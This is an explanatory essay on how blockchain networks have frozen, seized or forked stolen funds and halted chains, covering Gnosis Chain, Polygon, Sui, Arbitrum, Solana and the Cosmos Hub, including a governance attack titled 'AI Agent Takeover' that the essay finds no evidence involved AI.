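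Gnosis Chain, a smaller proof-of-stake network with Ethereum-compatible code, froze stolen funds with a soft fork and then changed balances with a hard fork, the sequence Ethereum had planned in 2016. In early November 2025 an attacker took about $128 million from Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts on several blockchains. About $9.4 million of this was on Gnosis Chain, and validators there adopted a soft fork to freeze it. As Batycka explains in *Gnosis Chain activates hard fork to recover $9.4M frozen during Balancer exploit*, the freeze kept the money from the attacker but also from its owners.

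On 12 December Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at Gnosis, which built the network, announced a hard fork for 22 December. He hoped to return the money by Christmas. DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* reported that a majority of validators installed the new software before the deadline. The fork moved the funds to an address controlled by GnosisDAO, which governs the network.

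The Gnosis Chain fork did not change the chain's history. Batycka describes it as a way for the network to "rewrite its recent history", and The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* opens in similar terms, but that wording would fit a rollback. Schommers told The Defiant that because the fork did not affect the history, it left the chain's "fundamental immutability" alone. But most people who ask whether a chain is immutable want to know whether anyone can take their money without their signature, and a majority of Gnosis Chain's validators had just agreed to do that to one address.

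Schommers also warned that nodes which failed to follow the majority "will get penalized". A day after the fork, the network's official account told the remaining operators to upgrade to avoid penalties. Barbosa (2025) lists possible consequences ranging from missed rewards to slashing in extreme cases. Slashing seems unlikely for an operator who merely kept the old software, because Ethereum's design slashes validators for contradictory votes. The more ordinary penalty is automatic. A validator on old software votes for blocks that the majority's chain does not contain, so that chain treats it as absent and reduces its stake.

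Objectors could have continued with the old chain, as the Ethereum Classic miners did, but under the same design they could not have finalized blocks there until the inactivity leak had shrunk the departed majority's stake. For an operator holding customers' deposits, upgrading was easier, even if they disliked the fork. Barbosa calls the fork "governance-approved", and the official account said that "our community of operators" had decided on it. The number of upgrades shows that operators accepted the decision, but not how many supported it and how many wanted to avoid a penalty.

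Schommers wrote that "in due course, validators should not be able to censor transactions", and asked the community to discuss how to use the power "it still has when acting in concert". Others wanted rules before the next case. One participant complained of unequal treatment because victims of earlier hacks on Gnosis Chain had received no fork. A commentator known as Ignas asked whether the network would now act whenever losses exceeded 5 per cent of deposits and, if so, why the threshold should not be 3 per cent. The Balancer loss was about 7 per cent of the network's deposits, which DL News put at $138 million. Sebastian Bürgel, the vice president of technology, said he would start drafting a framework in late January and submit it to GnosisDAO "if appropriate".

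Because of this work, the developers also postponed until the new year an update that would have kept Gnosis Chain compatible with Ethereum's latest version.

### The Polygon proposal, 2026

A similar edit was proposed for Polygon PoS, another proof-of-stake network, after two thefts on 29 and 30 October 2026. In the first, attackers used a compromised script from an outside supplier to take about 28 million POL, Polygon's own token, from users logged in to the prediction market Polymarket. In the second, part of a much larger theft from the exchange Binance, an attacker who had compromised an engineer's laptop took 46.63 million POL and about 6.2 million USDT, a dollar stablecoin.

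Polymarket and Binance asked Polygon for help. The block producers, whom the network's validators elect, added the attackers' addresses to a list of senders whose transactions their software refuses. Tether, the company that issues USDT, froze the stolen USDT. POL has no issuer that could freeze it, so only the block producers' list kept the attackers from moving the stolen POL.

The list was a weak barrier. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* reports that the software reads the list only at startup, so each change requires a restart or a change of block producers. The list also does not cover every route by which a transaction could move the tokens. The attacker tested it at once. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) describes a transaction with a fee of about 219,450 POL, or 10.45 POL per unit of gas. This implies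 21,000 units of gas, the amount a plain transfer needs. The fee was worth roughly $20,000 at the price CoinGape uses. The attacker also reportedly offered validators cash to lift the block.

A member of Polygon Labs' validator support team then proposed a hard fork. The fork would set the POL balances of five addresses to zero at a fixed block and credit the same amounts to recovery addresses. Four of the five together hold 23.86 million POL from Polymarket and the fifth holds the 46.63 million from Binance, for a total of 70.49 million, worth about $6.5 million. Both companies would first have to prove that they control the recovery addresses and confirm in writing that they are entitled to the funds. The total supply of POL would not change. About 4 million of the POL taken through Polymarket is not at the listed addresses, so the fork would not recover it.

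The proposal calls itself an extreme measure and rejects any general system for freezing and returning users' funds. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, the day for which Polygon had scheduled a governance call. The developers expected to need about two weeks to write and rehearse the change if it was approved, and validators would then have to install it. Polymarket had opened a channel for the attacker to return the money but had received no reply.

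### What an edit depends on

| | Ethereum, 2016 | Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Polygon, 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen that the edit covers | about 3.6 million ether (roughly $50 million) | about $9.4 million | 70.49 million POL (about $6.5 million) |
| What held it in place | The DAO's own waiting periods | a soft fork | the block producers' list |
| Time from theft to edit | 33 days | about seven weeks | at least three weeks |
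| Where it goes | a contract that repays investors | an address that GnosisDAO controls | wallets of Polymarket and Binance |

In all three cases people knew which addresses held the money. On Ethereum they could trace it to a single child DAO. Gnosis Chain's validators had identified the attacker's address when they froze it, and the Polygon proposal lists five addresses. Developers must write the addresses into the software before they release it, so an owner who can still move the coins can defeat the change by sending them to another address.

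Changing a balance by fork takes weeks, because people have to discuss, test and install the new software, so something else has to hold the money in the meantime. On Ethereum, the DAO's waiting periods, which were there for ordinary investors, happened to give the developers just enough time after the soft fork had failed. Gnosis Chain and Polygon had to freeze the funds themselves. A network that cannot freeze an address quickly will therefore struggle to change that address's balance, even if a large majority would support the change.

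Each case also had somebody to repay. The DAO's investors had tokens that showed what they were owed, while Polymarket and Binance could show that the POL had come from their users or their own wallet. This made the edits easier to defend as the return of property and made it clear who should receive the money. If the owner of an address had earned the coins through ordinary payments, there would be no victim to credit. The operators would have to destroy the coins or give them to a new owner, and either choice would need a different justification.

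## Freezing an address

In an address freeze, the coins stay where they are and the owner keeps the private key, but the network rejects any transaction signed with it. Gnosis Chain's validators and Polygon's block producers froze stolen money this way while they worked out what to do with it.

People use the word for four arrangements, which differ mainly in who has to act:

- Developers can compile a list of addresses into the software. Nodes that install the release reject transactions from those addresses, and every addition to the list needs another release.
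- Validators can each keep a list in a configuration file on their own machines. They can add an address without waiting for a release, although they may have to restart the node.
- A security council or another small group can hold keys to a contract that the whole network obeys. When enough of the group sign, the measure applies to everyone and no operator has to install anything.
- A company that issues a token can impose an issuer freeze by blocking an address in the contract that records who owns the token.

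An issuer freeze is the easiest to carry out because one company decides. Elem and Talmon list several, including Tether's freeze of $182 million in a case involving PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and a freeze of about $107 million in WLFI tokens belonging to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. But ether, like the POL stolen on Polygon, has no issuer, so a thief can avoid an issuer freeze by swapping stolen stablecoins for ether before the company acts.

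### Lists in the software

*Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a study by the security team at the crypto exchange Bybit, traces the compiled list to the VeChain network. In December 2019, a thief took about $6.6 million worth of VeChain's token from a wallet that the VeChain Foundation used to buy back tokens. The foundation then wrote a blacklist of 469 addresses associated with the thief and introduced a function that rejected transactions from them.

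A list of frozen addresses compiled into the software, like a ledger edit, cannot stop coins that move before operators install the new version. In October 2022, an attacker forged 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million, on BNB Chain, the network associated with the exchange Binance. The chain's developers added the attacker's address to the software, but at least $100 million had already left the chain.

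Compiled lists are public, since anyone can read the source code. A list in a configuration file is faster to change, but only those who have the file can see it, so users cannot check who is on it or whether all the validators have the same list.

### Sui and the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts on Sui, a proof-of-stake network. According to Bybit, a flaw in Cetus's mathematical code let the attacker manipulate prices in its trading pools with fake tokens. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reported that the attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators intervened. The other $162 million stayed on Sui in two addresses.

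Sui's software had included a blacklist setting since April 2023, though Bybit says the public learned of it only when the validators used it. The validators added the attacker's addresses to their configuration files and restarted their nodes, which then refused to process transactions from those addresses.

Validators holding a little over a third of the stake can keep a transaction out of a chain where blocks need approval from two thirds of the stake, so the freeze did not require every validator to take part.

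As on Gnosis Chain, the freeze also kept the money from its owners. Cetus asked for a vote on moving it, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, agreed to organise one. The vote concerned only the transfer, as distinct from the freeze, which the validators had already imposed without a vote.

Validators could vote yes, no or abstain, with votes weighted by stake. The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes side was larger. Under those rules, 26 per cent of the stake could have approved the transfer with 25 per cent opposed, if the rest abstained or did not vote. People who had delegated tokens to a validator could not vote directly, but they could move their stake to another whose position they preferred. They had at least two days to do so, because voting had to stay open that long even if the result was already clear.

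Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended on 29 May after two days instead of the scheduled seven. The foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral, but it still had an interest in the outcome because Cetus's plan to repay users relied partly on a loan from the foundation.

The upgrade then let another address act for the attacker's, under tight limits. For each of the two addresses, the new software contained three items:

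- the attacker's address
- a substitute address that could sign in its place
- the digest of one transaction, which is a hash of its exact contents

When the substitute signed a transaction, validators could check its digest against the one in the software. If the two matched, the validators treated the transaction as though the attacker had signed it. Any change to the amount or the recipient would have produced a different digest, so the validators would have rejected the transaction. The upgrade therefore did not give anyone a general power to sign for other people.

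Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, called this a hard fork and compared it with Ethereum's in 2016. The comparison is fair because both moved coins without the holder's consent. Sui's method was tidier because it used two transactions, which the foundation had promised to publish in advance, whereas Ethereum's developers changed the balances outside any transaction.

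The money went to a wallet with six keys, and spending from it required any four. Cetus, the foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each. Cetus was to propose payments, and OtterSec was to check them against the published plan before signing. The foundation would sign only if one of the others could not. This arrangement relied on the three keeping their word, because Cetus and the foundation together had enough keys to pay without OtterSec.

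Aptos, a network that shares Sui's programming language, added a similar blacklist to its software on 4 July 2025. Elem and Talmon's data on 705 exploits offer some support for that choice. Measures aimed at single accounts or features contained losses at least as well as broader ones and were slightly faster at the median. But the comparison may overstate how well narrow measures work, because operators can choose one only when they already know which address to name.

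### When only some block producers refuse

Sui's validators refused to approve the attacker's transactions, no matter who proposed them. Block producers who exclude an address's transactions only from their own blocks can only delay them.

Suppose a share *p* of block producers refuses and the network picks the producer of each block at random. The sender always waits for at least one block. With probability *p* its producer refuses, and the sender is then back at the start. If *W* is the average wait in blocks, counting the one that finally includes the transaction, then

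*W* = 1 + *pW*, so *W* = 1/(1 − *p*).

Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, which gives these waits when no slots go unused:

| Share refusing | Average wait | Time on Ethereum | Chance of still waiting after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 blocks | 24 seconds | about 1 in 34 million |
| 80% | 5 blocks | 1 minute | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10 blocks | 2 minutes | 7% |
| 99% | 100 blocks | 20 minutes | 78% |
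| 99.9% | 1,000 blocks | 3 hours 20 minutes | 98% |

Even with 99 per cent participation by block producers, a freeze delays a thief by only about 20 minutes on average. The thief needs only one willing producer, since a single block can include a transfer of everything in the account.

Ethereum went through something close to this after August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools people's deposits so that outsiders cannot tell who withdrew what. Most validators on Ethereum get their blocks from specialised builders through intermediaries called relays. Several relays, including the most popular, stopped passing on blocks containing transactions that involved the sanctioned addresses. For a time in late 2022, well over half of new blocks came through these filtering relays. But the validators who used them still voted for other validators' blocks, so Tornado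 Cash transactions still went through after a delay. With 80 per cent of blocks filtered, such a transaction would have waited a minute on average.

That delay would have become a freeze only if validators with more than half of the stake had rejected every block that contained a forbidden transaction. Rejecting blocks is a far more serious step than choosing a relay that filters transactions, because it would cost other validators their rewards and might split the chain. Much of the legal reason for filtering disappeared in March 2025, when the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list.

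A planned change to Ethereum, EIP-7805 or FOCIL ("fork-choice enforced inclusion lists"), would weaken partial refusals further. For each block, a small committee of randomly chosen validators would publish lists of transactions they had seen waiting. The other validators would then vote only for a block that included the listed transactions, unless the block was full or the missing transactions were no longer valid.

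A sender would then need one willing committee member rather than a willing block producer. Suppose the committee has 16 members and 80 per cent of validators refuse payments from an address. The chance that no member lists a payment from that address is 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8 per cent. The chance that the block's producer also refuses it, so that the payment misses the block, is about 2.3 per cent. The average wait falls from five blocks to just over one.

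A determined majority could still agree to ignore FOCIL's lists, but its members would have to break a rule openly. Validators who filter through a relay today don't break any rule.

### The Arbitrum council

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, meaning it processes transactions itself and records them on Ethereum. Contracts on Ethereum also control parts of how it works, and a 12-member security council can change those contracts in an emergency if nine members sign. In April 2026 the council used this power to take 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from a thief's address.

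The ether came from an attack on Kelp DAO three days earlier. Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its holders have deposited to earn rewards. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by a London law firm, explains that the attacker forged a message between chains and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH. The attacker then used these tokens as collateral on Aave and other lending platforms to borrow about $236 million in ether. Some of this ether ended up at an ordinary address on Arbitrum, to which only the attacker had the key.

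People can send instructions to Arbitrum from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox. Arbitrum's nodes carry out these instructions and rely on the Inbox to identify the sender correctly. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced the Inbox with a version that could name any address as the sender, used it to send an instruction in the attacker's name, and then restored the original contract.

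All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum kept running, no operator had to install anything, and the attacker had no warning that might have prompted a transfer. A council member described "countless hours of debates" beforehand, and the attacker could have moved the ether at any point during them. Travers Smith notes that law enforcement also had input.

The council sent the ether to an address from which only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could release it. Aave Labs, Kelp and three other companies proposed to spend it on restoring the backing of rsETH, and a preliminary vote approved this overwhelmingly. On 1 May, lawyers served Arbitrum's token-holder organisation with a notice that forbade it to transfer any property interests of North Korea. DL News reported that the lawyers' clients included relatives of a South Korean pastor whom North Korean agents abducted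 in 2000 and presumably killed. The relatives had won a $330 million judgment against North Korea in 2015 and wanted the ether to go towards paying it.

Their claim holds only if North Korea carried out the theft and the stolen ether counts as its property. Aave's American company asked the court to throw out the notice. On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett allowed a vote on transferring the ether to that company. According to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the restraint would follow the ether to its new holder, so Aave could receive it but not spend it.

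Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, put the revised transfer to a vote of token holders three days later. They stressed that a yes vote would not settle who owned the ether, because the judge still had to decide whether and when it could go towards the recovery. They expected to borrow replacement funds in the meantime so that Aave's users would not have to wait for the court.

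The council's action made this lawsuit practical. A court order could not have moved the ether while it was at the thief's address, because the thief would not have obeyed it. Once a known organisation controlled the ether and was about to transfer it to an American company, the supposed thief's creditors had someone they could sue for it.

### Whether moving coins is a freeze

The council's notice calls the ether frozen, but a freeze leaves coins in place, and the council moved these to another address. Like a freeze, the transfer was meant to hold the money until others could decide what to do with it, and the council could not spend it by itself.

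Freezing an address differs from moving its coins in three practical ways. If validators block an address by mistake, they can take it off the list, and the owner can use the coins again. Returning coins that have been moved requires a second transfer by the new holder, who may be subject to a court order by then. A freeze also covers anything the address receives later, whereas the council took only what was there on 21 April, and the attacker could keep using the address. Finally, a freeze creates no new holder for creditors to pursue.

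The Arbitrum action is better described as a seizure, because the council froze and moved the coins in a single step. Its effect resembles that of the ledger edits on Ethereum and Gnosis Chain, but it needed nine signatures, while those edits needed the agreement of most of the network's operators. Sui's validators froze the coins first and moved them only after a vote, which gave opponents a chance to object before the move. Arbitrum's token holders voted only on where the coins should go next.

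The council used a similar Inbox upgrade to seize coins on 30 October 2026, after the Binance theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

Elem and Talmon list another key-controlled measure, the Sonic network's use of a "freezeAccount" function in November 2025. Like VeChain's list, it applied to particular accounts, but Elem and Talmon class it as a decision by key holders and VeChain's as one by the network's governance.

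This power may bring legal duties for key holders. Travers Smith cites a 2023 case in which the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, an application on Ethereum, to recover stolen assets through a known weakness in its own code. The company's ability to do so was enough for the order, even though it had not designed the code for that purpose. Arbitrum's council has such an ability by design. The firm also warns that using the power carries legal risk, because investigators may trace stolen coins to the wrong address. An innocent owner might then sue whoever received the coins, and perhaps the people who moved them.

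### How many networks can freeze

After the Cetus theft, Bybit's security team examined the code of 166 networks that the exchange supports to see which others could block an address. It found that 16 could already do so and that another 19 might be able to with changes:

| What Bybit found | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A list compiled into the software | 5 | VeChain, BNB Chain |
| A list in a configuration file | 10 | Sui, Aptos, Harmony, Linea |
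| A list in a contract on the chain | 1 | HECO |
| No working freeze, but a basis for one | 19 | Cosmos Hub, Arbitrum, dYdX |

HECO, a network launched by the exchange Huobi, had the fastest of the three existing designs. An administrator adds an address to a list in a contract, and every node reads the updated list automatically. In practice, this is a freeze by whoever holds the administrator's key, though Bybit counts it as a separate type.

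The team used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, because reading so much code by hand would have taken too long. They first studied how Sui's blacklist worked and tried different prompts on Sui's code until the model identified the blacklist reliably. They then ran the best prompt on all 166 networks, and analysts reviewed the results.

The method is biased toward finding freezes that resemble those on the network used to tune the prompt, and Bybit gives no error rate for other networks. It does describe some mistakes. The model classified the Symbol network as able to freeze funds, but analysts found that the feature only let users refuse payments from addresses they chose. The team also concluded from one of Plume's code repositories that the network had no comprehensive freezing ability, then found the mechanism in a second repository. Plume nevertheless appears in neither the group of 16 nor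 the group of 19.

Sonic is also missing from both groups, although Bybit scanned it and Sonic froze accounts in the same year. Either the scan missed the freezing function or Sonic added it afterwards. Bybit also scanned Polygon, whose block producers had their own list by October 2026.

The group of 19 is harder to interpret. ForkLog wrote that these networks could activate the function "swiftly", and Elem and Talmon write that the networks could add it with relatively minor changes. Most of the 19 belong to the Cosmos family, whose software already has a list of blocked addresses to stop users from accidentally sending tokens to accounts that belong to the software itself. Bybit says that none of these networks had used the list against a thief, and that doing so would take a hard fork as well as new code. Even if the code change is minor, validators would still have to agree to it and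 install it.

By that standard the group could be far larger than 19. Gnosis Chain's validators froze the Balancer money with a soft fork, and any network whose operators will install new software can do the same. The scan is therefore a better guide to how quickly a network could freeze an address than to whether it could. It is only a rough guide to speed, because it was a search for blacklists. The scan listed Arbitrum among the 19 networks that would need changes first, but five months later Arbitrum's council emptied an address without a blacklist.

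## Stopping the whole chain

A halt stops every payment, whoever sent it, so nobody has to identify an address first.

News reports use the word for three different events:

- In a crash, the software fails and nobody has chosen to stop.
- In a precautionary stop, operators switch off a working chain to install a patch before anyone exploits a flaw.
- In a stop meant to trap someone, they switch it off because a thief has money on the chain and is moving it.

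Stopping a chain is an action against a particular party only if the stop is meant to trap that party, and the stop alone takes nothing from them. A transfer that a thief signs during the stop can go into the first block after the restart. Operators who want to keep the money from the thief therefore have to change something before they restart. On Cronos, they replaced the ledger with its state from before the exploit. The Defiant's *Cronos Restarts Chain by Rolling State Back to Before the Tectonic Exploit* reported that validators discarded almost 11,000 blocks, or close to two hours of everyone's transactions.

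### Crashes on Solana

Solana is the best-known example of a chain that stops by accident. Helius counts seven outages between December 2020 and February 2024:

| Date | Approximate length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 hours | A validator sent out two different blocks for the same slot, and nodes could not tell them apart |
| September 2021 | 17 hours | Bots flooded the network during a token sale |
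| April–May 2022 | 8 hours | Bots flooded it again while competing for new digital collectibles |
| June 2022 | 4.5 hours | A bug made nodes process some transactions twice and disagree about the result |
| September–October 2022 | 8.5 hours | An operator's backup machine produced duplicate blocks, and another bug kept nodes from settling on one |
| February 2023 | 19 hours | An oversized block overwhelmed the system that passes blocks between nodes |
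| February 2024 | 5 hours | Nodes got stuck in a loop while preparing an old type of program to run |

None of these cases involved validators deciding to stop a chain because of what somebody was doing on it. The two floods came closest, since particular people ran the bots, but those people were trying to buy things and the validators wanted to keep the chain running.

To restart Solana, the operators use a chat channel to find the last block that validators with more than two thirds of the stake had voted for. Each operator builds a copy of the ledger that ends at that block and computes its hash. If the hashes match, the operators have the same balances. They enter the block number and the hash in their settings, start their nodes and wait for validators with enough stake to come back online.

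When validators restart the chain from the last confirmed block, they keep every payment that users had been told was confirmed. With the chain already stopped, they could use the same tools to roll it back by agreeing on an earlier block.

A bug also stopped the Cosmos Hub, the central chain of the Cosmos family, during an upgrade in June 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable*. The developers fixed it quickly but then had to wait for enough validators to install the fix, which can be the longest part of an outage. *Neutron and the Hub*, a proposal on the Cosmos forum, criticizes several stops on a related chain, Neutron, that lasted more than 12 hours after its developers had sent out correct instructions, including one that lasted more than 19.

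Neutron, which then relied on the Cosmos Hub's validators, crashed in August 2023 while validators were running different versions of the software. The Hub's token holders considered slashing some of them afterwards. Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill* reported that almost 91 per cent of the votes cast by then were against it.

### Private patches on a running chain

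A public security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, because they can compare the new code with the old. Developers therefore sometimes give validators the fix in private and publish it once validators holding most of the stake have installed it. Solana's developers did this in August 2024 without halting the chain.

The flaw would have let anyone crash validators by uploading a malformed program and calling it. On 7 August the Solana Foundation sent operators a private message warning that a patch was coming. The message contained a hash, and well-known developers posted the same hash on their public accounts so that operators could check that the message was genuine without outsiders learning anything from it. Operators received the instructions a day later. By the time the developers told the public on 9 August, validators with about 70 per cent of the stake had installed the patch.

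They did it again in April 2025, after learning of a flaw in the code that checks confidential transfers, an optional feature that hides the amounts of some tokens. An attacker could have used the flaw to create such tokens without limit or take them from other people's accounts. Validators holding most of the stake had installed the patch within about two days, and the public heard of it in early May.

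These episodes made some people worry about what else the developers could arrange in private. A patch that blocked an address would work better if the owner did not hear of it until it was in force. But operators could read the changes before installing them, and they all benefited from keeping the network up. If asked to block somebody's money, some operators would have a reason to refuse, and one of them could warn the owner.

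### Stopping to install a patch

Solana's validators could install these patches at different times because patched and unpatched nodes still agreed on the results of ordinary transactions. Some patches change those results. If half the validators install such a patch on Monday and half on Tuesday, they will compute different balances in between and may be unable to approve a block. All validators therefore have to switch at the same block, which usually takes days to arrange on a running chain.

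On 19 August 2026, Cosmos Labs released a fix for a flaw in Cosmos EVM, a shared module it maintains that lets Cosmos chains run programs written for Ethereum. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers drained money from six chains between 20 and 25 August. Cosmos Labs told operators who could not upgrade immediately to halt.

That advice came late. Protos' *Cosmos Labs under fire over disclosure of bug affecting four blockchains* reported that the release notes recommended upgrading as soon as possible, but that Cosmos Labs had posted no warning on its official X account. KiiChain, one of the victims, complained that publishing a fix before telling the affected chains "hands the vulnerability to anyone reading the commit". CryptoPotato's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains to Halt* reported that KiiChain heard from Cosmos Labs two days after the release, without a recommendation to halt.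 KiiChain argued that an emergency halt would have been much faster than an upgrade, which validators have to review and test first.

The published fix may not have tipped off the attackers. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) describes a public report by another developer that explained exactly how to exploit the flaw. MANTRA, another victim, found that the developer filed it 11 hours and 45 minutes before the attacker's first probe, but that the attacker's wallet had received funds almost four hours before the report was filed.

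Halting quickly matters however the attackers learned of the vulnerability. XRPL EVM, a chain that nobody had attacked, published a timeline in *Preventive Response to Cosmos EVM incident*. At 23:45 UTC on 22 August, Cosmos Labs advised all unpatched chains to halt. Most of the delay that followed was because people were asleep. The XRPL EVM team read the advice during the night and began calling validators at about 04:30. Six of the 17 validators, with more than a third of the voting power, switched off their nodes within about half an hour, and the chain produced its last block at 05:02.

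Chains already under attack did worse. KiiChain's attacker repeated the same theft 18 times before the chain stopped, and took about 148 million of its tokens. On TAC, the attacker moved 2.99 billion tokens in one transaction, and the chain ran for roughly four more hours, according to XRPL EVM's timeline. MANTRA lost 720.9 million tokens and froze about 38 million of them, but the other 94.7 per cent had already left.

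### The Cosmos Hub's secret patch

Three months later, at 22:51 UTC on 30 November 2026, validators halted the Hub itself. The Hub's team announced nine minutes later that the halt was to fix a vulnerability that nobody had exploited. Blocks resumed at 11:05 the next morning, after a little over 12 hours.

The fix, version 29.2.0 of the Hub's software, Gaia, came only as machine instructions, without the human-readable source code they were compiled from. Altcoinlog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) quotes the release's warning that it "has no source code". The release notes gave little detail beyond the fact that it included security patches. An earlier release for a critical vulnerability, which NewReleases' *Gaia v25.3.2 Release Notes* reproduces, had come with the source code and instructions for building it.

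The team gave operators a checksum, which is a hash of the file. An operator could compute the hash of the downloaded program and compare the two. A match showed that nobody had swapped the file on the way, but it said nothing about what the program did. The team also gave a commit hash, which identifies a particular version of the source code, but operators could not inspect that version. They had to trust the team's word that:

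- the vulnerability existed and was serious enough to justify a stop
- the program fixed it
- the program did nothing else

In principle, the same procedure could deliver a ledger edit or a list of blocked addresses. Operators would notice an edit soon after the restart, because on-chain balances are public, but a blocked address might go unnoticed until its owner tried to pay someone. Nothing suggests that the Hub's patch contained an edit or a blocklist.

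Altcoinlog says the secrecy was meant to gain time while most validators still ran the vulnerable software. That reason is weaker when the chain is stopped, because nobody can exploit the bug there, and the Hub was not going to restart until validators with 67 per cent of the voting power had installed the patch. The team may have been protecting other chains with the same flaw, or operators who had still not patched after the restart, but it had not explained the bug by 1 December.

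The validators arranged the stop among themselves instead of filing an on-chain proposal, because a vote would have taken time and drawn attention to the problem. By 11:19 on 1 December more than 90 per cent of the voting power was back online. As with Gnosis Chain's fork, that figure measures how many operators complied but not how many approved.

### BNB Chain and Berachain

BNB Chain stopped in October 2022 to contain an attacker who had forged 2 million BNB. The attacker had twice submitted a false proof of deposit to the bridge to a sister chain, and received a million BNB each time. The attacker then used part of the BNB as collateral to borrow tokens that were easier to move to other networks.

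The chain's developers contacted its 26 active validators, out of 44 in total, one by one. The validators suspended the chain overnight and restarted it the next morning with software that closed the bridge and blocked the attacker's addresses. Roughly four fifths of the forged money was still on the chain, where the attacker could no longer use it.

The stop had kept those coins in place while the developers wrote and distributed the blacklist.

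Berachain, a proof-of-stake chain built with Cosmos software, stopped on 3 November 2025 because of the same Balancer theft that led Gnosis Chain to freeze an address. Berachain's own exchange used Balancer's design, and about $12 million of its users' deposits was at risk. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) reported that the team called the stop "purposeful" and promised to resume after recovering all the funds.

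The team warned that this would take "more than a simple hard fork", because the attack involved tokens other than BERA, the chain's native coin. A network's software records native coin balances directly, but other tokens are entries in contracts that each keep their own records. Reversing the theft therefore means changing those records consistently.

Miller (2025), in *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit*, reported that the foundation had distributed hard-fork software to validators, but that a day later it recovered the $12.8 million by working with a white hat, a hacker who claims to act for the owners' benefit. Berachain is therefore poor evidence that a network can take money back from someone determined to keep it.

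Smokey The Bera, a pseudonymous leader of Berachain, admitted that people might find the halt contentious and that the chain "doesn't benefit from the same degree of decentralization as Ethereum". He argued that protecting users' money was still the responsible choice. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT agreed, and so did Ignas, who would question Gnosis Chain's fork a few weeks later. Ignas thought there was "nothing to gain" by pretending the chain was decentralized.

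### The "AI Agent Takeover" vote

On 22 September 2026 the Cosmos Hub stopped because of a theft on another chain. Neutron, which by then had separated from the Hub, had gone into long-term maintenance earlier that year. Its tokens had become very cheap, but their holders could still pass proposals that gave someone control of applications on the chain.

Someone bought Cosmos Hub tokens for 20,199 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and used their voting power to pass a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". The buyer staked the tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Defiant. Other holders had almost no time to notice and vote against the proposal.

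The proposal gave the attacker control of the exchange Astroport and the staking service Drop. Their contracts held about $9.5 million, some 470 times what the votes had cost. The attacker began moving the money through the Hub to Ethereum. Neutron stopped, and the Hub's validators then stopped the Hub.

Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* gives figures for where the money was when everything had stopped:

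| Place | Approximate value | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron | $5 million | Trapped by Neutron's own stop |
| Cosmos Hub | $2.2 million | In the attacker's address, trapped by the Hub's stop |
| THORChain, a network for swapping coins between chains | $0.3 million | In an unfinished swap, due to return to the Hub address after the restart |
| Ethereum | $1.8 million | Out of reach |

Neutron's stop therefore saved about twice as much as the Hub's, on a chain that few people still used.

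The Hub was down for 24 hours and 48 minutes and resumed at 12:00 UTC on 23 September. Validators had agreed to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own coin, as part of the restart. The Defiant put the amount at 1.23 million ATOM and Protos at 1.2 million, but White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, gives 1.73 million. The refund from THORChain would explain only about a third of the difference. The lower figure seems more likely because two reports support it.

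The ATOM went to a wallet jointly controlled by several companies that operate Hub validators. The attacker had not signed the transfer, so this was a confiscation like those on Sui and Arbitrum. Stopping the chain had only kept the coins in place until the validators could carry out the confiscation. Some of the companies that agreed to it now also held the coins for the victims.

There is no good evidence that an AI system was involved, despite the proposal's title. Protos quotes the title but refers throughout to an attacker or a hacker, and White writes that "someone" bought the tokens. Neither reports that an AI agent wrote the proposal, cast the votes or controlled the addresses. The attacker has not been identified, and a person with a script could have done everything here. Anyone who submits a proposal can choose its title, so the title alone does not show that an AI was involved.

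The case is also unusual because the Neutron attacker bought votes on the open market and won, whereas Harmony's attacker forged tokens and The DAO's thief exploited a programming error. The attacker had even more clearly followed the Hub's own rules, since the ATOM arrived there through ordinary transfers. The Hub's validators acted within hours because they regarded the vote as theft, although no software on their own chain had failed.

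### What a halt costs everyone else

While the Hub was down, nobody could send ATOM, stake it or withdraw it from staking. iProUP's *Paralizaron de emergencia la red de la criptomoneda ATOM por una falla* (2026) notes that the November stop also blocked transfers routed through the Hub between other chains, although those chains kept running. Borrowers could not move ATOM to add collateral to loans elsewhere, even if the price was falling.

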